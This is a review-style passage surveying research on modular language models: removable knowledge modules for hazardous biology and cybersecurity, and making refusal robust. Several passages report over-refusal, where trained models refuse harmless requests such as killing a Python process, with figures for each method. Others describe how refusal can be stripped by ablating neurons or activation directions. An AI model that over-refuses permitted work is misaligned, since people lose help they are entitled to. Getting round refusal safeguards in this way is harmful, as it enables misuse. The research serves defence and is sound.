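*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. The model, trained on children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, but only the eight most active neurons in a layer can pass on a signal at any position. A median of 12 MLP neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. These circuits are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which cover a whole task and include parts of attention heads. The neurons were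 also easier to describe than those in a dense model with the same loss. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell which texts activated it 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the dense model's neurons and 50% for guessing.

The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to reach that loss, while the dense model needed only 1,024. Cutting the number of active neurons in the sparse models from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times as many total neurons to keep the loss constant. The model also has to calculate the input to all 8,192 neurons before it can pick the top eight, which limits the savings in compute. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the extra width is practical for large models, because mixture-of-experts models, which use only some groups of neurons for each piece of text, already get 8 to 64 times the width without a proportional increase in compute.

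## Whether whole domains can be kept in separate parts at low cost

Keeping individual behaviours separate takes a lot of extra compute in models with sparse weights, but separation might take less if each part serves a whole domain, such as biology or mathematics. The model would then need far fewer parts, and the domains could share a part for what they have in common, such as grammar. Mixture-of-experts models are an obvious place to look for such parts, because their MLP blocks are already divided into experts.

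### Mixture-of-experts routing

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model replaces one large MLP block with many small ones, called *experts*. At each position in the text, a *router* uses the activation vector to calculate a probability for every expert. Only the few experts with the highest probabilities process the vector, and the layer sums their outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

Experts in standard models seldom specialise in subjects. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts that a standard model used for them, and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A biology article contains all of these, so the model needs every sort of expert to process it, and nobody can pick out a few experts as the biology module.

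### A shared pool of experts for each document

Wang and colleagues designed EMO to change this without giving the model domain labels. They assume that a document is usually about one subject, so they restrict all its tokens to the same pool of experts. The pool consists of the experts with the highest router probabilities, averaged over the document.

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and the pool holds two. The router gives one token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and another token 0.1, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.15. The averages are 0.3, 0.325, 0.25 and 0.125, so the pool consists of experts 1 and 2, which have the highest averages. The second token would have gone to expert 3, but must use expert 2 instead. Over many documents, sharing a pool favours experts that are useful for a whole subject.

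Two details of the training mattered. Mixture-of-experts models usually train with a penalty for using some experts more than others. If the penalty covers only a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts, while the pool limits them to a subset. Wang and colleagues therefore measured usage over a much larger batch, where all the experts can be used evenly even if each document uses only its own pool. They also drew a random pool size for each document. In shorter training runs, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 33.6% on the general knowledge test MMLU when it could use all its experts, compared with 38.1% for a model trained with random pool sizes.

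The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token, with 8 of 128 experts active in each layer. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens, alongside a standard model with the same architecture and data. They conclude that the full models perform equally well, but EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests. It got 12.0% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, compared with 13.9% for the standard model, but 42.8% on MMLU, compared with 42.4%. If separation lowers scores here, it does so by one or two points.

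The benefit appears when most of the experts are removed. For each domain, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by how strongly the router favoured them on a few example questions, and kept only the highest-ranked. EMO lost about 1 percentage point with a quarter of its experts and 3 points with an eighth. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points after the same cuts. A fall of 15 points would leave it at about 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

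| Experts kept in each layer | MMLU score of EMO | MMLU score of a standard model that used document pools only in the last 50 billion tokens of training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

These models are weak, which makes the losses look smaller than they are. With 16 experts, EMO loses about a sixth of its margin over guessing. The comparison with the standard model may also be a little unfair, since only EMO used small pools during training. But the standard model's performance still fell sharply when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced models, so this difference in training probably isn't the whole explanation.

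The experiment shows that a small set of experts is nearly sufficient for a domain. It doesn't show that the set is necessary, or that other domains could do without it, because Wang and colleagues only tested keeping modules, never removing one from the full model. They suggest that applications for children could in future switch off the experts for gambling or adult content. Two findings make it plausible that this would partly work. The experts used for different domains overlap much less in EMO than in a standard model, though mainly in the later layers. Small sets of experts also did worse on MMLU's miscellaneous questions than models of the same reduced size trained from scratch, as one would expect if each set lacked knowledge of other subjects.

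### Confining what is learned to chosen parameters

To make a domain removable, a developer can decide in advance where the model will store it. During training, each weight changes according to its *gradient*, which measures how the error would respond to a change in that weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of masking gradients according to the data. If a biology text can change only the weights in one region of the network, the network has to store what it learns from the text in that region.

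In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology ran through the whole network but updated only the reserved parts. A tenth of the other articles ran with the reserved parts switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the network as usual. At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

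Shilov and colleagues compared the model with the deleted module to filtered models, which never saw the biology articles. At any given level of general ability, their model was worse at biology than the filtered models, as they intended. Filtered models still learn some biology from articles about other subjects. In the model with the reserved module, much of that knowledge apparently went into the module before it was deleted, even though nothing forced it to. Once a region specialises in a subject, training on similar texts mostly changes that region, an effect called *absorption*.

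Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so the training included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

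Deleting biology left the Wikipedia model with slightly higher error on general topics than an ordinary model, a difference that Shilov and colleagues equate to 5% or 6% of the training compute. The knowledge was also hard to restore. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to match the ordinary model in the subject, the same number as the most strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity on unwanted subjects, needed only 13 million.

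### Several removable modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several domains with a method called GRAM, which adds small MLP modules beside the main MLP block, or *core*, in each layer. The core is always active, and a text's label determines which module is active alongside it. Texts from a special domain always update their own module and sometimes the core as well. Anyone running the model can then switch each module on or off.

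The *compute ratio* measures a model's performance. A ratio of 0.94 means that the model's error equals that of an ordinary model after 94% of its training. In one experiment, a model was trained on children's stories, with four topics, such as alien encounters, assigned to modules.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after an attempt to retrain them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
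| GRAM, one model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, a separate model for each set of topics | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| DEMix, equal modules without a shared core | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM did almost as well as filtering with a fifth of the training compute, because filtering needed five models. The ratio for a removed topic was still 0.77 because most of what helps to predict a story about aliens is ordinary language, which the core still has. Performance on different topics stayed near the ordinary model's level when their own modules were on and fell well below it when those modules were off, so the modules pass something close to a double dissociation test.

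In DEMix, an older design without a shared core, each module had to learn basic language from its own share of the data, and none learned it well. These results show how much a shared core matters for separating domains with little loss in performance.

Roland and colleagues then trained models on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Both methods removed domains more thoroughly in larger models. Roland and colleagues speculate that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while larger ones learn more domain-specific content. When half the labels were missing, the compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Absorption probably explains the difference.

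Each module is a tenth as wide as the core, so running the model with one module adds up to 10% to the active MLP parameters. Storing all four adds about 197 million parameters to a model of 800 million, and ten modules of this width would double the size of the MLP blocks. Narrower modules may sometimes be enough, since Shilov and colleagues reserved less than 2% of the MLP neurons for biology.

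### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead moved hazardous knowledge into new experts in three existing mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, they found the eight experts that the model used more for hazardous texts than for general ones, copied them, and weakened the originals. In further training, hazardous texts updated only the copies, while general texts updated only the original experts, with the copies switched off. The router learned to send hazardous texts to the copies and general texts to the original experts. Finally, the researchers removed the copies and used a light version of RMU to clean up the remaining hazardous knowledge.

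The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when Jin and colleagues took the new experts out of the cleaned-up model.

| Model | Domain removed | Loss on test of hazardous knowledge | Loss on MMLU | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Biology | 48.4 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Intern-S2 | Biology | 32.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 | Biology | 37.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | Cybersecurity | 18.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
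| Intern-S2 | Cybersecurity | 26.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 | Cybersecurity | 9.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |

Most of these removals are quite specific, but in the last one Gemma 4 lost as much on school mathematics as on cybersecurity. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning, the mathematics loss was much smaller (2.2 points, against 11.1 on cybersecurity). The table leaves out damage from the rest of the procedure. Qwen3.5 had already dropped from 82.4% to 80.1% on MMLU before its biology experts were removed, so its total loss was 5.2 points.

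The new experts did not hold all of the knowledge. Before the clean-up, removing them from Intern-S2 lowered its score on hazardous biology by only 15 points, from 79.4% to 64.3%. After the clean-up, removing them lowered it by 32 points. The first drop was apparently smaller because the rest of the model could still answer many of the questions. Similarly, removing GPT-2's name-mover heads does far more harm when their backups are removed too.

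Jin and colleagues also report that the removal persists after fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens of ordinary training data, the biology score of Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while that of a version that had only undergone RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they fine-tuned the model with its new experts in place and removed the experts again afterwards. This is a good test of what happens when a developer continues training before release. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a user fine-tunes the released model, which no longer has the experts to absorb anything.

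### What separation costs in learning

A shared core also makes learning faster, and research on multitasking gives a formula for how much. *Multitasking* here means doing several tasks in a single pass through the network. For example, a drone might receive an image and a GPS position, and report either an object's type or its location in the image. Each input can lead to each output, which makes four tasks. If the network encodes the image once and uses that code for both outputs, it learns quickly, because practice at one task improves the code for the other. But if the drone tries to name the object from the image and locate it from the GPS position at the same time, both codes reach both outputs and interfere. Giving each task its own neurons prevents this, but then the network has to learn to encode the image twice, once for each output.

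Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, analysed a simplified network with M inputs and M outputs. They divided the outputs into Q groups and gave each group its own hidden neurons, so that the network could do up to Q tasks at once. The number of training steps t needed to learn all the tasks then follows

t² ∝ Q/M.

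Learning time therefore grows with the square root of Q, the number of tasks the network can do at once. A network that can do four tasks at once takes twice as long to learn as one that shares everything, and one that can do nine takes three times as long. The network also needs Q sets of hidden neurons. The formula assumes that the network is linear once the relevant parts are switched on, and that the designer chooses those parts. In simulations of ordinary non-linear networks, Musslick and colleagues found the same pattern when tasks used the same inputs. When tasks had nothing in common, sharing barely sped up learning but still harmed multitasking.

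Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, using the drone's four tasks and a deeper network that processes simulated images. The more neurons the tasks shared, the faster the network learned and the more mistakes it made when doing two tasks at once. Training it to do two at once made it represent the tasks more separately and slowed learning. Even tasks that shared no assigned neurons interfered slightly. According to *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), even modest sharing severely limits how many tasks a network can do at once.

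Ravi and colleagues point out that running two copies of a shared network also allows two tasks to be done at once, but this takes more memory and compute. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) treats the choice between sharing and separation as an optimisation problem whose solution depends on the demands of the environment.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to domains in a language model. A question about a drug trial may need both medicine and statistics, so domains have to work together. In GRAM, performance on virology stayed the same when the other three modules were also on, although training never used all four at once. Roland and colleagues also trained *adapters*, small sets of weights, separately on top of a finished core model. These matched GRAM when used one at a time but generally got worse when several were on together. Separate parts can still interfere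 if they all add their outputs to the same activations.

### Storing the same concept several times

Training can also separate things that belong together. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, gave language models the same kind of English text in up to eight versions. Each version assigned its own number to every word, so "apple" might be 50 in one and 16,434 in another. Grammar and meaning were identical across versions, so an efficient model would learn English once and attach a separate vocabulary for each version.

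The models largely failed to do this. A 42-million-parameter model trained with eight disguises took five times as many steps to reach a given error as one trained with a single disguise. Learning each version separately, with no sharing, could take up to eight times as many. The final error also rose with the number of disguises in models from 1 million to almost 1 billion parameters, which suggests that the models used up capacity on duplicates.

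The disadvantage disappeared when Howe and Wingate started training with the same values for "apple" in every disguise, even though the values were free to drift apart. But ordinary training from random values did not find this better solution, and showing the models translations between disguises often failed to help. The models soon translated almost perfectly, but with few disguises they still treated the versions as separate subjects. They shared more when training included eight disguises and a large proportion of translations.

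Such copies waste parameters without providing a backup, like the two adders in the network of Csordás and colleagues. In another experiment, a model learned facts about 15,000 fictional people from biographies and from questions and answers. When the two formats had separate vocabularies, the model could recall almost none of the facts in one format if it had learned them only in the other, so if the part for one format failed, the other could hardly take over.

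But the same experiment shows that mixing can be worse than separation. A small model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts when prompted with a biography. Adding the questions and answers to its training data lowered this to 51.5% with separate vocabularies and to 18.8% with a shared one, while recall in the question format was nearly perfect in both cases. Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats compete for capacity and that separate vocabularies reduce the loss in recall.

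Disguised vocabularies are an extreme case, since real languages share names, numbers and some words. Models trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia did slightly better than models with completely separate vocabularies. Howe and Wingate trained these models only briefly and don't claim that larger models behave the same way.

### Whether the trade-off has moved inside the module

Separating domains into modules carries a much smaller penalty than separating single behaviours. The measured penalties for domain modules are around 5% of training compute or a few points on general tests, while sparse models with readable circuits need at least 100 times as much compute as dense ones. But the domain methods also separate much less. In GRAM, all domains share the attention layers, embeddings and core. None of the methods is designed to separate behaviours within a module, so a virology module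 could be as entangled as an ordinary MLP block.

The side effects of removal suggest that closely related knowledge is often hard to separate. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, ten subjects in biology and health accounted for 57% to 75% of the total loss on MMLU, although they make up only 15% of the questions. Deleting knowledge of biological weapons while keeping knowledge of vaccines would need a finer division, and these topics overlap far more than biology and law do. The shared knowledge would have to go into the core, where it could not be deleted, or into both modules, which would take extra parameters. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible in such cases, whatever the method. Separation is therefore efficient for domains that have little in common beyond general language, while the trade-off largely remains between related topics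 within a module.

A module that can be removed cleanly is also a single point of failure for its domain. The new experts in Intern-S2 made up about 3% of the total. Removing them lowered the score on hazardous biology by 15 points even before the clean-up, while removing the same number of original experts at random lowered it by half a point. A developer who wants to delete the domain would want this sensitivity, but it would be a weakness in a domain that users depend on.

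Losing only part of a module may be less serious. EMO's MMLU score fell by 1.5 points when Wang and colleagues halved a domain's experts from 32 to 16, but they discarded the least relevant experts. When they instead chose the experts to keep at random, scores soon fell to chance as the sets got smaller. The core is a more serious weak point, because every domain depends on it and the modules contain too little general language to replace it.

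Unlike entangled knowledge, a module can be backed up outside the network in case of accidental damage. Jin and colleagues saved the experts they removed from Qwen3.5, and putting them back raised the model's score on hazardous biology from 32.4% to 80.8% without retraining. A stored copy takes disk space but none of the running model's capacity. It only helps if someone notices the failure and restores the module, whereas a backup inside the network can take over within the same forward pass.

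## Safety behaviour: spread out, separable or easy to correct

Developers who put knowledge of hazardous biology in a removable module want deleting the module to remove that knowledge completely. But they want a model's refusal of harmful requests to be hard to remove. Anyone who can edit the weights can easily remove refusal that depends on a few parts of the network. Developers also need to be able to adjust refusal themselves, because models trained to refuse harmful requests often start refusing harmless ones too, which is called *over-refusal*.

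### Three ways to train refusal

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates good answers, including refusals. In *reasoning-based training*, it imitates answers that first explain why the request is safe or harmful. In *preference training*, it learns to favour the better of two answers to each request.

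Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal to be *spread out* over many components, *separable* from general ability (so that making the model refuse more doesn't make it worse at other tasks), and *correctable* by small, local edits. None of the methods achieved all three, a result they call an alignment trilemma.

The results for Gemma show the trade-offs of these methods. Before the training, the model complied with 72.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, one of two test sets that include disguised requests. XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

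| Training of Gemma-2-9B | Harmful requests answered, StrongREJECT | Harmful requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Score on 200 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% | About 53% |
| Reasoning-based | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% | About 42% |
| Preference | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 45% |

After preference training, the model answered none of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, but it refused almost a third of the harmless requests in XSTest. After reasoning-based training, it answered 7.9% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and refused 0.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which looks like a good compromise on those two tests. But it still answered 38.6% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, and writing out its reasoning before each answer takes extra compute.

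This contrast didn't appear in Llama, where preference training did better than reasoning-based training on all three safety tests, including over-refusal (34.4% compared with 42.8%). The training data for the supervised and reasoning-based methods contained 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety-related ones, while preference training used 11,179 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, apparently without the ordinary requests. Some of the over-refusal after preference training may therefore come from the data.

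Nguyen and colleagues examined how concentrated refusal was by estimating the effects of the most important attention heads and MLP blocks, on a scale where 1 is the whole difference between refusing and complying. In Gemma, supervised and preference training gave all these components similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47. Reasoning-based training produced less even effects, with one MLP block working strongly against refusal and the attention heads having little effect.

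They tested whether safety behaviour could be corrected by adjusting activations while the model ran. In the preference-trained Gemma, an adjustment across several layers lowered over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%. Harmful compliance rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% on a sample of WildJailbreak, and the MMLU score stayed at 45%. Adjusting a single attention head made over-refusal slightly worse.

How well safety behaviour could be separated from general ability depended heavily on the base model. Pushing the reasoning-trained Gemma towards refusal cut harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2% and left its MMLU score almost unchanged. Pushing the supervised Llama model towards refusal lowered its MMLU score from 35.5% to zero. Qwen was in between, and its result depended on which layers the researchers adjusted.

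### How much of the trilemma comes from the definitions

Being spread out and being easy to correct conflict almost by definition. If many components each contribute a little to refusal, an edit to one of them can't change much. Nguyen and colleagues compare one failed edit to the Hydra effect, in which other parts compensate for a change. The adjustment across layers worked better because it changed a direction that many components share. A small edit can therefore correct a spread-out behaviour if it makes a change along one direction, but probably not if it changes only one component.

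The verdict on the preference-trained Gemma also depends on how strictly one reads the criteria. Its refusal is spread out, and its MMLU score held steady when the researchers adjusted refusal, so it seems to meet their definition of separability. They count its over-refusal as a failure of separability, which is reasonable but a different test. Similarly, they object to reasoning-based training mainly because it needs extra compute, which is not one of the three properties. They set no numerical thresholds for passing.

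The trilemma is a pattern in nine trained models and does not prove that the three properties exclude one another. The study did not test the combination of preference and reasoning-based training, which might do better than either alone, or methods that generate new training examples as the model learns. It tested only models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. When the researchers ran the same preference-trained Gemma twice, 18 of 256 harmless requests changed from refusal to compliance.

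These properties also differ from modularity, ablation robustness and parameter efficiency. A behaviour that needs all of ten equally important components is spread out, but it fails if any one of them does. Separability is closer to modularity, although Nguyen and colleagues mostly strengthened or weakened refusal and did not attempt a double dissociation. Correctability depends on both modularity and the size of the edit. The study doesn't address parameter efficiency, because it never varied a model's size. The trilemma therefore provides little evidence about whether finite capacity forces a choice among modularity, robustness and efficiency.

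### Training several routes to refusal

Engineers call a system *fail-closed* if a fault leaves it in a safe state, like a gas valve that shuts when the power goes out. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong try to give refusal this property by training the model in rounds. In each round, they look for a direction in the activations that the model currently uses to refuse. They block that direction and all those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. On harmless requests, they block nothing and train the model to answer as the original did. The finished model runs with nothing blocked.

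They tested five models against six kinds of attack that work through the prompt.

| Model | Successful attacks, before and after | Harmless XSTest requests answered, before and after | Average accuracy on general tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 58.5% → 57.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
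| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 67.5% → 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 68.4% → 68.0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%, and accuracy on general tests never fell by more than a point. The models became less useful mainly on harmless requests that look harmful. Gemma2-9B answered all of these requests in XSTest before the training and 76% afterwards, while the share of ordinary requests it answered hardly changed (97.4% to 96.2%). The XSTest figures are rough because they come from 50 requests per model, and they may be optimistic because the training data included 200 other requests from the same collection.

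Developers can control some of this over-refusal during training. Coalson and Hong varied the weight given to harmless requests when training Gemma2-2B. Raising it from zero to the highest setting increased the share of harmless requests the final model answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, while successful attacks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. A refusal mechanism can therefore be easy to adjust during training even if it is hard to edit afterwards.

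The method also seems to create real backups. In Llama3-8B, five of the ten directions each made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests when added to its activations, so each of the five can trigger refusal by itself. With all ten blocked, the model still answered only 1% of harmful requests. Coalson and Hong also tested a version of the training that blocked only the newest direction in each round. This version also produced several directions that could trigger refusal, but with all of them blocked, the model answered 97% of harmful requests. Having several directions that can each trigger refusal is evidently not enough to provide backups, because the directions may still depend on one another.

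It is unclear what supports refusal when all ten directions are blocked. The last five hardly respond to harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have created a non-linear mechanism that a search for directions would miss. The protection is also incomplete, since Llama3-8B still complied more than 80% of the time under one kind of attack outside the main tests. Coalson and Hong did not test models trained to reason at length, which may refuse differently.

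These backups needed no extra parameters, and each training step took about twice the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. The lack of extra parameters is consistent with the capacity argument, because Llama3-8B's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions and ten directions for one behaviour use very little of that space. Protecting thousands of behaviours this way would be a much harder test.

The training made refusal less separable, since deleting the neurons behind it now does more damage to other abilities. Robustness increased and modularity fell, at least at the level of neurons. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a behaviour that nobody should remove.

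### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, protect refusal against the loss of neurons rather than directions. Their method, *distributed safety alignment*, ranks MLP neurons by how much they support refusal and silences the top 8,000 throughout training, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. It also silences a random 15% of the other neurons at each step to prevent refusal from concentrating in another small group. The model is also trained to answer harmless requests under the same conditions. No neurons are silenced after training.

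The random silencing is a form of dropout, which favours spreading any feature, including refusal, over many neurons. Xie and colleagues support this with a simplified calculation, which they present as a local explanation, not a guarantee that the resulting routes to refusal are independent.

In Qwen2.5-7B, weakening refusal past a fixed threshold originally required removing 183 neurons. After the training, it required removing 8,004, about 44 times as many. In the standard test, which removes about 3,700 neurons, the original model answered 89% of harmful requests and the trained model answered 3%.

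Spreading refusal out hardly reduced the model's usefulness. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 4.0% to 4.8%, and the score on GSM8K's mathematics problems rose from 73.6% to 80.7%. Ordinary safety training also raised the mathematics score, to 78.0%, so spreading refusal out probably isn't the main reason for the rise. The score also held up after the 3,700 neurons were removed, so damage to the model doesn't explain its low rate of harmful compliance. But weakening refusal requires removing more than twice as many neurons, and general ability wasn't tested after that many removals. The tests therefore can't show whether removing refusal would now damage other abilities, as it does after fail-closed training.

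The good results depend on the settings. When Xie and colleagues silenced only the top 1,000 neurons during training, the model answered no harmful requests in the standard removal test, but it also answered only 32.5% of harmless ones. A low rate of harmful compliance can simply mean that a model refuses nearly everything. When the team used a different rule to choose which neurons to remove, the model answered more than half of the harmful requests.

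Spreading refusal over more neurons also did not reliably spread it over more directions. In one of the two models Xie and colleagues checked, refusal still depended heavily on a single direction. Similarly, "open quotation" in the mixed four-neuron layer uses every neuron but only one direction. A designer who wants refusal to survive damage to neurons and damage to directions has to train and test for both.

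### Refusal circuits vary between searches and drift during training

Researchers have trouble agreeing on which parts of a model currently produce refusal. This complicates protecting those parts, which otherwise seems simpler than building new ones. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four methods for locating a model's "safety region". They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and measured the overlap, which is the number of components found with all ten sets divided by the number found with at least one. For the method that selects neurons, the overlap was between 0.48 and 0.62 in four models, but it fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 when they excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests.

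Overlap across ten sets is a strict measure, because a neuron that appears in nine of them counts as a disagreement. But the fall suggests that the most consistent part of the region consists largely of neurons the model also uses for other tasks. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) similarly found that the directions with the strongest effect on harmful behaviour also strongly affected useful behaviour. Gemma's steady MMLU scores in the study by Nguyen and colleagues show that the severity of this entanglement varies between models, or at least between tests.

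Even a single model can have several circuits for refusal. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of MLP neurons that could produce refusals with all other MLP neurons switched off. Independent searches of the same version of Llama-3-8B found circuits that overlapped by only 26%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Removing one such circuit from the base model eliminated its refusals, but an independent backup should have preserved them. Two circuits of equal size with a 26% overlap share about 41% of their neurons, so removing one also damages the other. The search may also have produced some of the variety. The circuit in the base model refused 100% of harmful requests, although the full model refused only 48%, so the search may have partly created the refusals, as it created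 behaviour in Drori's nonsense task. A circuit that refused everything would also score 100% on harmful requests.

The circuits also change as training continues. Yu and colleagues tracked one through successive versions of a model during safety training, starting each search from the previous result. The overlap between neighbouring versions fell from 98% to 78%, and the later circuits overlapped with the original by only about 60%. Starting from the previous result makes the circuits look more stable than independent searches would, but the search can also introduce changes that don't come from training. Repeating the same chain of searches on an unchanging model would show how large those changes are.

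Refusal directions also drift during ordinary instruction training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) describes a steady shift in three models, with the largest change early on. *RefusalGuard* (2026) links such changes to weaker refusal and reports that stabilising the representation during fine-tuning preserves much more of the model's safety while keeping it competitive on its new task. Protecting the place where a model computes refusal is less dependable. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that identifying that place did not make it defensible.

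### Confining refusal to one circuit

Yu and colleagues propose confining safety training to one refusal circuit instead of spreading refusal out. They suspect that safety training harms other abilities by changing weights those abilities use, so they find the circuit before training and allow only its weights to change.

In Llama-3-8B, the confined training led to 1.6% over-refusal on XSTest, compared with 18.8% after ordinary supervised safety training. The model also answered fewer of the harmful requests in HarmBench (5.7% compared with 17.0%) and did slightly better at school mathematics. But it answered more of the unsafe requests in XSTest (62.0% compared with 50.5%). It had answered 64.5% of them before any safety training, so the confined training changed very little on these requests.

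As a control, Yu and colleagues trained a random set of neurons the same size as the refusal circuit, to separate the effect of changing few weights from that of changing the right ones. Over-refusal was also low, at 2.8%, so most of that benefit comes from making a small change anywhere. The choice of neurons mattered more for harmful requests. Over four training runs, the model answered an average of 5.5% of HarmBench requests when the refusal circuit was trained and 20.3% when random neurons were trained.

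Confining refusal to part of a network should make it easier for a developer to find and adjust, but it may also leave fewer backups. Yu and colleagues did not compare how well refusal survives damage after confined and ordinary training, so it isn't known whether their method reduces robustness, or by how much.

### Refusal should stay and dangerous knowledge should go

In the same network, refusal can be hard to remove while dangerous knowledge is easy to remove, because robustness and modularity are properties of particular behaviours rather than of the whole network. A model could have ten routes to refusal and store all its virology knowledge in one module. Refusal and knowledge removal also complement each other, because a model without the virology knowledge reveals less if refusal fails, and refusal can block the many harmful requests that need no specialist knowledge.

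It is hard to make one behaviour robust without making others robust too. Dropout spreads out whatever a network is learning, and the self-repair in GPT-2 arose without anyone choosing which behaviour to protect. Fail-closed training is selective because it blocks directions only on harmful requests and rewards only refusal there. Distributed safety alignment also silences neurons on harmless requests, so it might spread out general knowledge, including knowledge that someone later wants to delete. Xie and colleagues did not test this.

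Removing knowledge could also weaken refusal. A model may need some biology to recognise a dangerous request, and safety training could place part of the model's refusal mechanism inside the biology module. A developer combining the two approaches would have to delete each module in turn and check that the model still refuses harmful requests on other subjects.

Making refusal hard to remove also makes its mistakes harder to fix, and the right balance depends on who can edit the model. If a company keeps the weights secret, outsiders can't delete components, so the company can use a refusal mechanism that is easy to correct. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can edit them and the company can't recall the copies. The company therefore has to fix over-refusal before release, and it matters much more that refusal is hard to remove.
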